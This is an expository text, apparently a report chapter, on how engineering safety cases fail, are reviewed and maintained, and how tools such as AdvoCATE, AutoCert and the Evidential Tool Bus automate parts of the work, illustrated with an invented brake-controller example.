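The most common error in the vertical separation case was evidence that didn't bear on the claim it was meant to support. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence for the validity of the flight crews' training design. Three of the four statements supporting it reported only that someone had specified some part of the training. A training course can be completely specified and still teach the wrong thing. Checking that each claim has something attached would not reveal this error.

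Both reviewers of the whole-airspace case objected to the argument that Europe's airspace is safe because each region follows the rules. The argument left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in adjacent regions, and evidence that each region is safe doesn't show that those handovers are safe.

The Opalinus Clay case had the lowest rate of fallacies, about one every 11 pages, compared with three a page for vertical separation and seven a page for the whole airspace. It was also the only one the reviewers read as prose rather than GSN. This doesn't show that GSN causes errors, because a page of GSN contains more separate claims than a page of prose and makes weak steps easier to see. The two air traffic cases were also preliminary, so their authors could still have corrected the fallacies.

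Greenwell and colleagues judged only the form of the arguments, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety contains a fallacy. An argument without fallacies can also rest on an incomplete hazard analysis, and a count of fallacies leaves out errors of that kind.

Greenwell and colleagues turned their results into a list of 33 fallacies for engineers without training in logic. They left out formal fallacies, which are errors in deductive logic, because engineers can write a purely deductive argument in formal notation and have a machine verify it. Detecting most of the listed fallacies requires judgement, such as deciding whether a sample is representative or a comparison is fair. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), proposes using software for part of this work, because manual review needs expensive expertise.

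The list also leaves out deliberate deception, on the assumption that it doesn't occur in safety arguments. The Nimrod handover shows a limit of that assumption, because even if an argument contains no lie, someone can mislead the people who must approve it about how much of it is finished.

### Why there is no general error rate

To calculate how often safety cases are wrong, researchers would need a representative sample of complete ones. Companies keep most of theirs confidential because the documents describe product designs, known weaknesses and unresolved hazards, which competitors, attackers and lawyers could use. Greenwell and colleagues could find only eight public safety cases, across six fields of engineering. The owners who publish may also be the most confident in their safety cases, so even a careful study of public cases could underestimate the rate.

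Researchers would also need a way to count errors consistently. In the vertical separation case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were instances of one repeated inference. Counting that inference once reduces the total to 15. Reviewer B marked every instance, while reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest.

Apart from irrelevant evidence, the reviewers' agreed list for that case contained 13 fallacies. Reviewer A had found ten of them and reviewer B the other three. Each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different passages. A third reader might therefore have found errors that both missed, so 29 is better understood as a minimum for what these two people considered fallacious.

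Substantive errors are even harder to count, because a missed hazard doesn't appear in the documents. An expert in the system may notice it when reading the case, or people may discover it when something goes wrong, if they discover it at all.

A regulator could estimate an error rate more easily than a university, because it can read confidential cases. ONR could in principle count how many of the cases it assesses have each of the problems on its list, and publish only the totals. Those totals would still cover only cases that operators had already reviewed internally, and only errors that inspectors noticed.

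### How practitioners check safety cases now

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases in various industries. The most common methods they used to gain confidence in a case were peer review, defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and comparison against checklists. The researchers recruited people from their own professional networks, so the answers may not be typical, and the interviews don't show how many errors each method catches.

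The three methods suit different errors. Checklists help find omissions that somebody has met before, so they are useful against clerical errors and some well-known fallacies. Peer reviewers can judge whether a report supports a claim, but they mostly see what the author chose to include. Writing defeaters forces people to look for what is missing. For the brake controller, a defeater might be "water in the connector could imitate a pedal signal", but somebody has to think of that possibility first.

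Specialists disagree about how much confidence an answered defeater should add. Some think answering the doubt about water only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised it. Others think it justifies more confidence than before, because the engineers looked for a problem and dealt with it. The second view seems right if the search was serious, but a team could also raise easy doubts to get credit for answering them.

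Researchers have also proposed many ways to express confidence as a number. Typically, someone assigns a degree of belief to each item at the bottom of the argument, then uses these values to calculate confidence in the top claim. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident in each of G2, G3 and G4, the claims about the sensor, the software and the electronics. If G1 needs all three and they are independent, confidence in G1 is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

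Simply multiplying the confidence in each item gives a result that depends heavily on the size of the case. The Large Hadron Collider case has 70 items of evidence. If the top claim needed all of them, 99% confidence in each would give 0.99⁷⁰, or 49%, confidence in the top claim. An author could raise the number by merging or deleting items, without making anything safer. Methods built on Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another) can correct for this with extra settings, such as how strongly each claim depends on the one below. But a person has to choose those settings, and the final number can look more objective than the judgements that went into it.

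The practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed preferred non-numerical methods and had concerns about numerical ones, with good reason. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published worked examples for several numerical methods, had little success, and found some of the results implausible. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

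A simpler measure is the number of defeaters, or doubts, that have been answered. If the engineers raise five doubts about the brake controller and answer four, they report "4 out of 5", which isn't a probability. The count is easy to check, but it can penalise thoroughness, because a team that answers 45 of 50 doubts appears to have done worse than a team that raises two and answers both.

Interviewees also named barriers to checking confidence by any method, including extra work, poor guidance, and results that depend on who interprets them. Diemert and colleagues recommend that researchers connect new methods to the reviews that engineers already do.

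### Confirmation bias, late writing and paperwork

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) groups the criticisms of current practice under three headings, drawing on the Nimrod inquiry and on Nancy Leveson, the best-known academic critic of safety cases.

Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and overlooking evidence against it. Safety cases invite this because their top claim is usually that the system is safe, and everything beneath it has to support that claim. ONR sees a sign of this bias when the experts an operator consults nearly always conclude that no further work or investment is needed. To counter the bias, Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong.

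After-the-fact assurance means starting the safety case when the design is finished. By then, changing the design is expensive, and the author is under pressure to show that the existing one is acceptable. Kelly calls one result the "apologetic safety case", in which the author explains away a flaw because nobody wants to pay for a redesign.

When people treat a safety case as paperwork, their goal becomes a finished document. Haddon-Cave says the Nimrod case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, and the customer signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Some consultants had secretaries prepare safety cases for other military equipment. A safety case produced this way can be useless even if it has no clerical errors.

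Writing a safety case late makes the other two problems more likely but not inevitable. The Large Hadron Collider team also wrote its case late, but unlike the Nimrod team, it set out to find doubts and had the system's own engineers check them.

Many researchers have responded with new notations or more automation. Hawkins argues that existing notations already provide everything that is needed, and that a better process would do more good. His method has six stages:

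1. Develop the risk argument, which covers only the causes of hazards and how the design controls them.
2. Identify possible challenges to it.
3. Choose a strategy for dealing with each challenge.
4. Carry out those strategies.
5. Have someone independent review the case.
6. Monitor the case and update it when the system or its operation changes.

The first stage uses Kelly's six steps for building a GSN argument, but after each round of dividing a claim, the author has to go through stages 2 to 4 before continuing. In Hawkins's insulin pump example, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the first round divides it into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Ordinarily the author would then divide each of these. In Hawkins's method, the author first has to ask what could be wrong with the division itself, for instance whether those are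 the only hazards, and the claims count as proposals until they survive this check.

Hawkins also keeps the reasons for trusting the evidence out of the main argument. Staff qualifications and the quality of test tools go into separate confidence arguments, linked to the points they support, and claims about how people operate the system go into a third set. Mixing these tends to produce long, rambling arguments in which readers struggle to find how the design controls the hazards. A shorter main argument also leaves reviewers more time to look for errors of substance.

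Hawkins's view is strongest for those errors. No notation would have shown BAE Systems that the Nimrod's bay lacked a fire suppression system, but requiring someone to challenge each claim might have led an engineer to check. His view is weaker for clerical errors, because software checks thousands of links faster and more reliably than any process that depends on people's attention.

The insulin pump example shows how to follow the method, but not whether it reduces errors. Testing that would require teams to build cases for the same system with and without the method, and reviewers to count what each team missed. The method also requires continuous work during development, which few of the organisations in Stålhane and Myklebust's interviews did. Independent review, the fifth stage, was already part of the plan for the Nimrod, so a company that adopts the method has to check that reviewers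 read the case.

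## What does it take to keep a safety case up to date?

A safety case covers one version of a system in one setting, so a change to either can make the case wrong. Engineers do a change impact analysis to work out which evidence and claims the change may invalidate. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires developers who modify software to identify the affected modules and the earlier safety activities to repeat. Like most standards, IEC 61508 gives little detail on how to do this.

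Some changes that undermine a safety case are never reported to the engineers. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes that drivers act on the buzzer, but if it sounds too often they may learn to cancel it by reflex. The assumption would then be false, even though the train still matches its design and nobody has filed a change request.

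### Damage and recovery

Kelly and McDermid's method for maintaining a GSN safety case has three steps for finding damage to the case, followed by two for repairing it.

1. Recognise that something challenges the safety case.
2. Find the nodes it affects and put a cross through them.
3. Follow the arrows from those nodes to see which claims might fail.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Work down from the highest damaged claim, restating claims and replacing evidence until the argument holds again.

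How far the doubt spreads in step 3 depends on the type of node. A cross on an item of evidence casts doubt on every claim that relies on it. Changing a claim affects the claims above it, the support below it and the context beside it. Changing an assumption or a piece of context affects the claim it is attached to and everything below that claim, because lower claims inherit it.

These rules are designed to mark too many nodes, so an engineer then decides which ones the change affects. Kelly and McDermid suggest writing the reason beside each node the engineer clears, because a wrong "no impact" decision can hide the change's other effects.

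Kelly and McDermid's worked example is a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which has to respond in under 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. Then someone finds a flaw in the analysis tool. The engineer crosses out the analysis and the 2.7-second claim, but the tests still support the 5-second claim. The engineer could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair, or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool, which Kelly and McDermid consider the most effective option. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, the engineer changes the 2.7-second claim to 2.9 seconds and leaves the 5-second claim as it is.

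The gap between 2.9 and 5 seconds stops the change from spreading. Kelly and McDermid therefore recommend building safety margins and independent kinds of evidence into an argument from the start. This costs more at first, and the benefit depends on how good the second kind of evidence is. Tests rarely trigger the slowest path through a program, so the 2.4-second test result is weaker support than the margin suggests.

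The method can also miss dependencies between items of evidence, because a GSN diagram links evidence to claims but not usually to other evidence. If a failure analysis supplies numbers to a fault tree, a change to the analysis also undermines the fault tree, and the engineer has to know that before starting on the diagram.

### Changing one number in the brake controller

Jaradat and Bate warn in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* that a seemingly minor change can have a major effect, because the parts of a safety case depend so heavily on each other. The brake controller can illustrate this, with invented figures.

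The controller discards the pedal reading when its two sensors differ by more than 5% of the pedal's travel. On cold mornings the sensors drift apart and drivers get false warnings, so the engineers propose raising the limit to 8%, which changes one number in the code.

When the sensors agree closely enough, the controller uses their average, but it ignores any average below 3% so that vibration can't apply the brakes. Under the old limit, a faulty sensor could read 5% while the driver's foot was off the pedal. The average was then 2.5%, which the controller ignored. Under the new limit, the faulty sensor could read 8%, which makes the average 4%, and the car brakes lightly by itself.

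| Item | Effect of the change | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software requirement | 5% becomes 8% | Whether the technical requirement above it still holds |
| Source code | One constant changes | Whether other functions that use the constant, such as the warning lamp, should change too |
| Unit tests | A 6% difference should now pass instead of being rejected | Whether the new expected result is safe, or only matches the new code |
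| Fault-injection tests (Sn1) | The old test, with one sensor stuck at 50%, still passes | Whether to add tests between 5% and 8% |
| Hazard and safety analyses | The entry for a sensor that reads too high is now incomplete | Whether a small undetected error could be dangerous |
| Claim that a faulty sensor does not cause braking (G2) | Loses its support until the tests are repeated | Whether it is still true |
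| Circuit board analysis (Sn3) | None | Why there is none |

Software can follow the trace links to most of these items, but it would probably miss the 3% rule, which is a separate requirement. Trace links usually run from a requirement down to its design, code and tests, so the two requirements aren't connected unless someone recorded a link between them. The unit tests would still pass, because the comparison works as specified, and MC/DC coverage would not drop. An engineer would find the problem by asking what an 8% error does to the car, but not by only changing "5%" to "8%" in each document.

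On the GSN diagram, the engineer crosses out the test report and the software verification report because both describe the old version. This puts G2, G3 and the top claim in doubt. The engineer should also doubt assumption A1, that the hazard analysis found every credible cause, because it missed a small undetected sensor error. Everything beneath the strategy depends on A1, so doubting it puts the whole diagram in doubt, including the circuit board analysis. The engineer can resolve the doubt about the circuit board analysis by adding a sentence explaining that the limit exists only in software.

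Kelly and McDermid suggest that the engineer making the repair ask whether they can weaken the claim, restrict its context, or find more evidence. Weakening G1 to allow light braking would require a new hazard rating and probably trials with drivers. Restricting the 8% limit to freezing weather would make the temperature sensor part of the safety argument. More evidence wouldn't help, because the claim is false.

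The engineers could instead change the design so that the controller ignores averages below 5%. The worst average from a faulty sensor is 4%, so the car would no longer brake by itself. But drivers would have to press the pedal further before the brakes respond, which calls into question another claim, that the car brakes promptly on request. The engineers would have to return to step 2 for that claim, and might need new trials of how the pedal feels.

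Once the new tests pass, the engineers work down from G1, check that each claim still reads correctly, and replace the references to the old reports. Independent reviewers then check the result. They need the reasons for the "no impact" decisions as well as the updated documents, because mistakes are hardest to see in those decisions.

### What engineers reported in 2013 and 2014

The most detailed survey of this work is old. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) is based on answers collected between November 2013 and January 2014. Respondents were recruited through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, and 97 of the 129 responses were kept. The respondents came from 16 fields, most often aerospace, and had worked in 28 countries. They named 47 safety standards, most often DO-178. The sample was not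 random, so the percentages may not hold for industry as a whole.

An earlier survey of 52 practitioners from 15 countries found that they mostly checked by hand how a change to one piece of evidence affected the others (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2015, *Evidence management for compliance of critical systems with safety standards*). The larger survey asked about 14 types of evidence separately. The table gives the share of respondents who analysed the effects of a change entirely by hand, and the share whose tools reported the effects and left people at most a veto.

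| Type of evidence that changed | Entirely manual | Highly or fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% | 1% |
| Life-cycle plans | 65% | 4% |
| Staff competence records | 64% | 0% |
| Information on reused components | 59% | 3% |
| Results of manual checks | 56% | 4% |
| Safety cases | 56% | 3% |
| Design specifications | 42% | 5% |
| Safety analysis results | 41% | 12% |
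| Requirements | 40% | 10% |
| Test case specifications | 39% | 11% |
| Architecture specifications | 35% | 4% |
| Results of checks by tools | 33% | 22% |
| Source code | 32% | 21% |
| Traceability records | 25% | 20% |

These figures are counts of respondents and don't measure hours of work. They show that automation was furthest along for material that was already structured, such as code and trace links, but even there only about a fifth of respondents had highly automated tools.

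An assumption that is valid in one context can be invalid in another, as *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) points out. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost shortly after launch because its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without re-examining an assumption about horizontal speed. De la Vara and colleagues cite the accident as an example of badly managed assumptions.

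Respondents named 98 different tools. In-house tools were the most common for nine of the 14 types of evidence. IBM's requirements database DOORS was the most common for requirements and trace links, and many people used Excel or Word. Respondents also named specialist products such as ASCE, an editor for safety cases, but no commercial tool was used for every type of evidence.

Ninety people reported how often they met certain problems. The table shows the share who met each one in most or all of their projects.

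| Problem | Most or all projects |
|---|---|
| Insufficient tool support | 50% |
| Difficulty estimating the effort a change will need | 47% |
| Vast number of artefacts to trace | 41% |
| Trace links too coarse to show the consequences | 38% |
| Too few trace links | 37% |
| Difficulty determining the effect on safety | 33% |

Better tools might help less than the first row suggests. Respondents with more automation didn't report noticeably fewer problems, and experience made little difference either. Of the 76 people who suggested improvements, two-thirds mentioned information, such as trace links, guidance and training, and about a third mentioned tools.

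Safety cases changed less often than one might expect. About 29% of respondents said that changes elsewhere had affected the safety case in few projects or none, and how often the safety case changed was not strongly related to how often other evidence changed. De la Vara and colleagues suggest that engineers may finish changing the evidence before they write the safety case, that many changes may not affect the argument, or that companies may be failing to update the safety case. They consider the third a real concern, but the survey can't distinguish between the three explanations. The first is consistent with Stålhane and Myklebust's interviews, which found that safety cases were written late.

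*Safety Case Maintenance*, a later review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima of literature up to the end of 2020, still described maintenance in industry as manual, error-prone and expensive. The review covered published methods and did not survey companies, so it isn't a second measurement of industry practice. It found no method that handled a changed assumption about the operating environment, so engineers had to check by hand every argument that depended on that assumption.

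### Hours and records at one company

Two studies describe the daily work in more detail at what appears to be the same company, which makes industrial control systems with more than a million lines of code. Before changing the code, developers have to fill in a form with about a dozen questions, including which documents need to change, which tests to run and which requirements to retest.

For *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India. The researchers estimate that a developer spends 50 to 100 hours a year on change impact analysis, or one analysis a week lasting one or two hours. Of the 12 engineers who gave an average time per analysis, two said less than an hour and seven said four hours or more. At four hours each, weekly analyses would take about 200 hours a year.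 But one senior engineer thought a typical developer did only 20 analyses a year for bug fixes, which would take 80 hours at that rate, within the estimated range.

In an organisation with 200 developers, 50 to 100 hours each would come to 10,000 to 20,000 hours a year, many times the 735 hours that Viger and colleagues' team spent writing the Large Hadron Collider case. Not all of this is extra work. One senior developer said that exploring a problem would take almost as long without the formal analysis, because engineers have to understand a fault before they can fix it.

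The engineers struggled to work out which requirements, documents and tests a change affected, especially tests only indirectly connected to it. None named the code as a major difficulty. One was unsure whether his answers were right and had no way to check, saying, "I am the judge." A junior developer proposed reviewing the analyses before submission, as the company already did with code.

*Enabling Traceability Reuse for Impact Analyses* (Borg, Gotel and Wnuk, 2013) examined 4,845 completed forms from nine years of development. The forms contained 9,395 links to 1,259 requirements, test descriptions, hardware descriptions and other documents. The survey by de la Vara and colleagues incorrectly says the study covered over 10,000 forms.

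In 37% of the reports, the developer had listed no affected documents. An engineer explained that many changes concerned details too small for the documentation to cover. That is plausible, but an empty answer doesn't show whether the developer checked carefully or at all. The company kept systematic trace links only for safety-classified parts, and only from requirements to code. A developer starting from a faulty line of code had to search old reports, browse documents or ask a colleague.

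Borg, Wnuk and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System*, then tested whether software could use such old reports to suggest which items a change affects, and found the idea promising. In the earlier study, Borg and colleagues had warned that engineers might stop looking for effects the tool didn't suggest.

### Frequent releases and retrained models

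The control system company saved effort by grouping changes. During early development, engineers wrote one analysis for a whole feature. They analysed each bug fix separately only after the code was complete. A company that sends new software to its cars every month has little time for that early phase, because a version is always close to release.

Only some of the work shrinks with the size of the update. Suppose a monthly update changes 20 of the brake controller's 1,000 software requirements. If each has about ten artefacts behind it, engineers have about 200 items to check. But vehicle trials, independent assessment and a review of the whole argument may take weeks even for a small update. If they take four weeks, a monthly schedule leaves no time for other work. Different cars may also be running different versions, since some owners postpone updates, and the safety case has to cover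 every version still on the road.

Cârlan and colleagues repeat an estimate that changing one line of avionics code costs about $1 million and takes a year. The estimate comes from a blog post by a company that sells security training to programmers, so it is a poor basis for a budget.

Frequent releases also weaken evidence from use. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that its automated cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs 300 million miles without one. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take three years. With monthly releases, each version drives only about 8 million miles, from which the developer can show at best a rate below one fatal crash per 2.8 million miles. It therefore has to argue, for each release, that miles driven by older versions still count as evidence for the new one.

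Retraining a machine-learning model makes its safety case harder to keep up to date, because training can change millions of the model's internal numbers at once. With no trace links to follow, engineers can't assume that a model retrained on more night-time images still works in rain, so they have to repeat the tests for every condition. They also need new test images if they trained the model on its past failures, because it may recognise a picture it has already seen without having learned to recognise similar ones.

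### Updating the case from operating data

Regulators have responded by asking companies to prepare for changes. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires car makers to run a management system for software updates. The maker must assess whether each update affects a function that the authorities have approved, and keep a record of the assessment.

Under guidance the FDA reissued in August 2025, a manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The safety argument then has to cover a procedure for producing new versions, so it depends on whether the planned tests would catch a bad one.

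Companies also learn about faults from outsiders. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, recalled its driving software because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded such incidents with cameras on its buses. Waymo could install the new software remotely, but any safety case for the earlier version would have had to treat each incident as evidence against the claim that the cars stop for school buses.

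Researchers have tried to automate this kind of update. Cârlan and colleagues review five methods in which software monitors a running system and adjusts its safety case. All five handle only changes to certain system settings, such as configuration, and not new hazards or requirements. In some, the software switches to another safety case when the system reconfigures itself. Only one, called dynamic safety cases, goes some way towards calculating how a change affects the rest of the argument, and the reviewers found no details of how to implement the calculation.

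A simpler version could work for the brake controller. Suppose the safety case assumes that a pedal sensor fails dangerously once in 10 million hours of driving. A fleet of 50,000 cars, each driven 400 hours a year, covers 20 million hours, so engineers would expect two failures a year. If garages report nine in a year, the chance of seeing nine or more at the assumed rate is about one in 4,000. Software could mark the assumed failure rate as doubtful, follow the links to the claims that depend on it, and alert an engineer the same day.

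The engineer would still have to find out whether the cause was a bad batch of connectors, a new kind of road salt or a fault in the design, since each would require a different change to the argument. The count also depends on garages recognising and reporting the failures. The monitor can only count events that someone thought to include, so it wouldn't have revealed the light braking caused by the 8% limit unless the engineers had listed that as a hazard.

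## Why have conventional tools not replaced the manual work?

Engineers have had software for safety cases since the 1990s. Denney and Pai name the Safety Argument Manager as perhaps the first such tool, and its later versions linked arguments to fault trees and failure analyses. Today's conventional tools, which follow fixed rules instead of using a language model, draw diagrams, fill in templates, convert proofs and rerun tests, but each kind leaves some of the work to people.

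| Kind of tool | Input | Output | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram editor | Claims and links that an engineer enters | A diagram with linked documents | All the reasoning |
| Pattern filler | A template and tables of hazards or requirements | A branch of argument for each row | Write the template, fill in the tables, judge the evidence |
| Generator using system models | A model of the system, safety analyses, a list of evidence | An argument that follows the system's structure | Word the top claim, decide when evidence is sufficient |
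| Proof converter | Source code, a formal specification, axioms | A claim and a proof for each step of a calculation | Check that the specification is right and matters for safety |
| Evidence workflow | A script of claims and the tools that support them | New results after a change | Write and check the script, interpret the results |
| Hierarchical viewer | A finished diagram | A shorter diagram with some branches folded away | Review the whole argument, including the folded parts |

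### Diagram editors and argument patterns

Adelard's diagram editor ASCE is a mature product and possibly the one practitioners use most, according to Denney and Pai. An engineer draws the claims, strategies and evidence in ASCE, which can pull in passages from other documents, update them when the documents change, and compare two versions of an argument. This removes some clerical work, such as finding outdated references. The D-Case editor, a research tool, can also connect an item of evidence to a running system and change its status when a reading leaves the permitted range. In both tools the engineer still writes every claim and decides what supports it.

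Software that fills in patterns saves more writing. AdvoCATE, the toolset that Denney and Pai developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, fills in the blanks from tables. One pattern starts with a claim that a hazard is mitigated and works down through the hazard's causes to a claim that a safety requirement holds. Another starts with that last claim and works down to a verification method and its result. The software repeats a branch for each row and joins the two patterns where their claims match. For the brake controller, one row might contain the hazard of unrequested braking, a faulty pedal sensor as the cause, the requirement to discard readings that disagree, and the fault-injection report.

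Colleagues of Denney and Pai used this method on a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft, turning more than 500 requirements into an argument with well over 2,000 nodes. At the CERN team's rate of about 1.5 hours per node, 2,000 nodes would take 3,000 hours, though an engineer copying repetitive branches by hand would work much faster.

Filling in the tables is the hard part, and people do it before the software generates anything. In Denney and Pai's published example, the generated claims state only that a numbered requirement holds. The node above each test result, where an engineer should state exactly what the result establishes, contains only the placeholder "Evidence Assertion". If an engineer enters the wrong test in the table, the software still generates a well-formed branch that ends in the wrong test.

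AdvoCATE can also check an argument's structure. An engineer can search for every claim that refers to a regulation, or test whether every claim eventually leads to evidence. Part of the argument for Swift, the unmanned aircraft at Ames, failed that test, and the software listed the unfinished claims. The test is good at catching clerical gaps, but it would pass a claim supported by an irrelevant report. Irrelevant evidence was the most common fallacy in the vertical separation case that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed.

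### Arguments built from system models

A generator can also work out the branches itself by following a model of how the system fits together. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) describes such a tool from Vanderbilt University and demonstrates it on a remote-controlled car that has to brake before it hits the car in front. The tool takes diagrams of which components depend on which, and a 14-entry table recording what each component does, how the team tested it, and under what assumptions it works.

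The generator repeats three operations. "Seal" searches the table for evidence that supports a claim and closes the branch if there is enough. If there isn't, "Expand" follows the diagrams to the components involved and creates a claim about each. "Link" reuses evidence from another branch. For the claim that the car brakes in time, the generator creates claims about detecting the obstacle, measuring its distance and applying the brakes. The distance claim leads to the laser sensor, whose tests provide enough evidence to close the branch. After six rounds, every branch ended in evidence.

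People translated the safety requirement into the top claim, linked each test to a component, wrote the assumptions and decided when the evidence was sufficient. The example contains errors in this manual work. The requirement is that the distance to the car in front stays above a safe minimum, but the inequality in the top claim's formula is reversed, so it literally requires the car to be too close. The generator would build the same argument from either version, because it follows the links between components and does not interpret the formula.

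The argument also joins its two driving situations, a stationary car in front and a moving one, with "or", although the car has to be safe in both. Under the method's rule for confidence scores, "or" takes the higher value, so if the engineers scored the argument 0.9 for a stationary car and 0.5 for a moving one, the top claim would get 0.9. None of the generated claims covers whether the safe minimum is long enough to stop in, a question that someone who understands brakes would probably ask early on. These are mistakes in a prototype, and some are easy to correct, but the generator cannot detect them.

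*Andromeda* (Retouniotis, Papadopoulos and Sorokos, 2025) connects the argument to more of the engineering data. Its algorithms assemble the argument from a system model, the results of safety analyses, and patterns based on what several standards have in common. It also helps assign development assurance levels, the grades from A to E that civil aviation gives to functions and components.

Software is well suited to assigning these grades. Suppose a Level A hazard can occur only if two independent channels fail together. The aviation rules let the developer build one channel to Level A and the other to Level C, or both to Level B. Either channel can be the Level A one, so there are three choices. A system with ten such pairs has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and Andromeda searches for a cheap one. The engineers still have to estimate what each grade costs, keep the model in line with the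 real design, and show that the channels in each pair are independent, because the cheapest allocation may be unsafe if they share a power supply.

### NASA's Swift study

Denney and colleagues published the most detailed measurements of how much of an argument a tool can generate. In 2011 they built one slice of a safety case for the Swift aircraft, from the claim that it is safe down to individual lines of the autopilot's code.

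Denney and colleagues wrote the upper part of the Swift aircraft's safety case by hand. They listed the hazards and argued down from the aircraft to its electronics during the descent phase of flight, then to the software, the autopilot, and the module that moves the control surfaces. The last handwritten claims were that the software calculates the right commands for the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and the elevators, which pitch it. Denney and colleagues were not experts on Swift, and getting time with the experts was a bottleneck. They rated the likelihood and severity of the hazards themselves and warned that these ratings did not reflect the aircraft's actual risks.

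For the lower part, they used a verification tool called AutoCert, which works backwards through the code from the value it has to check:

1. Engineers write a formal specification, a set of axioms, and descriptions of the calculations they expect to find in the code.
2. AutoCert finds where the code sets the aileron command and traces the values it depends on. The command depends on the roll error, which depends on the desired roll, which depends on the heading error, and so on back to the points on the planned route.
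3. At each step, AutoCert writes verification conditions, which are formulas that have to be true for the step to be correct.
4. Automated theorem provers try to prove the formulas.
5. A conversion program turns each step into GSN nodes, with the proofs as evidence, and attaches them to the handwritten claim.

Many of the formulas concern angles. If the aircraft is heading 170 degrees to the right of north and should be heading 170 degrees to the left, simple subtraction gives an error of 340 degrees, although a turn of 20 degrees is enough. The code corrects for this by subtracting a full circle, and the provers have to show that the result is a valid heading error. AutoCert produced 51 conditions for the ailerons and 13 for the elevators, and a set of five provers proved all 64.

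| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims in the slice | 220 |
| Claims that the tool generated | 152 (69%) |
| Claims developed as far as evidence | 157 (71%) |
| Lines of code verified, of those behind the two lowest requirements | 47 of 51 (92%) |
| High-level safety requirements addressed | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Hazards addressed | 2 of 14 (14%) |

The 69% is a share of the claims, not of the work. AutoCert produced 152 claims from 51 lines of code, about three per line, because every small step in a calculation gets its own claim. A handwritten claim that the team has found every hazard also counts as one, even if it takes weeks to support. The percentage also depends on how much of the handwritten argument the team completed. If the team had written 30 more claims for each of the 12 hazards it left out, the slice would have had 580 claims and the generated share would have been 26%, even though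 the tool had done the same work.

Most of the unfinished work was in the handwritten part. The report's tables give the number of generated claims as both 152 and 154. If 154 is right, 136 of the generated claims (88%) were developed, compared with 21 of the 66 handwritten claims (32%). Denney and colleagues also calculate a hazard coverage of 74%, but that is only the share of existing claims about hazards that were developed. They report the 14% alongside it and think a reader needs both.

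The proofs cover less than the claim they support. They show that the code calculates the intended kind of quantity in the intended way, but not that the values stay within safe limits or that the program never divides by zero. AutoCert also assumes that the mathematical library functions are correct, so someone has to inspect or test them. The aileron proof relies on 20 stated assumptions, such as that a certain variable contains the current heading. Nobody had yet validated the axioms, and a wrong axiom could let a prover accept wrong code.

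The measures don't include the hours spent on the axioms and specifications, so the study can't show whether generating the claims was quicker than writing them by hand. That work would be more worthwhile if the same axioms served several aircraft, as Denney and colleagues hoped they would.

AdvoCATE later made the process more convenient. An engineer can select a claim written in English, choose "Formalize" from a menu, supply the formal version and start AutoCert. The software adds a claim that the formal version correctly represents the English one. The theorem provers can't prove that claim, because one of the two versions is in ordinary English.

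### Workflows that rerun evidence

Some tools aim to keep the evidence up to date. The Evidential Tool Bus connects separate testing and verification programs and reruns them when something changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a system that parks a car without a driver. The safety requirement was that the car must not be moving if it collides with a pedestrian.

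The argument is a script in Datalog, a language in which a rule makes one statement true when several others are. The rule for "the parking system is safe" requires valid requirements, safe components and a safe overall system. Each claim at the bottom of the script calls a program through a wrapper, a short piece of code that passes files in and out. The programs can run on computers belonging to different companies, which suits a car whose parts come from several suppliers.

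When a requirement changes, the framework reruns the steps that use it directly, then reruns later steps only if the earlier results change. If someone rewords a requirement but its formal version stays the same, the compute-heavy simulations don't have to run again. For the brake controller, this would automate much of the retesting after a monthly update.

The results still need interpretation. One of the connected programs, OpenSBT, searches for situations in which the car behaves dangerously and outputs the failing test inputs with recordings of what happened. The wrapper adds the testing claim to the database once those files exist, so a list of near-collisions can appear under the claim that the system is safe until an engineer reads and interprets it.

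A mistake in a wrapper can also go unnoticed. OpenSBT needs a specification of the safety requirement and a description of the car's operating conditions. The interface passes these as two files, but the wrapper printed in the paper reads the same file for both. This may be only a slip in the listing, but a program with this mistake could still produce test results that support the claim while testing the car under the wrong conditions.

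Sorokin and colleagues found the scripts manageable for a simple workflow, but people have to write and check them by hand, and a full safety case would need many more nodes. They demonstrated only part of the argument for the parking system and left the rest of the tools for future work.

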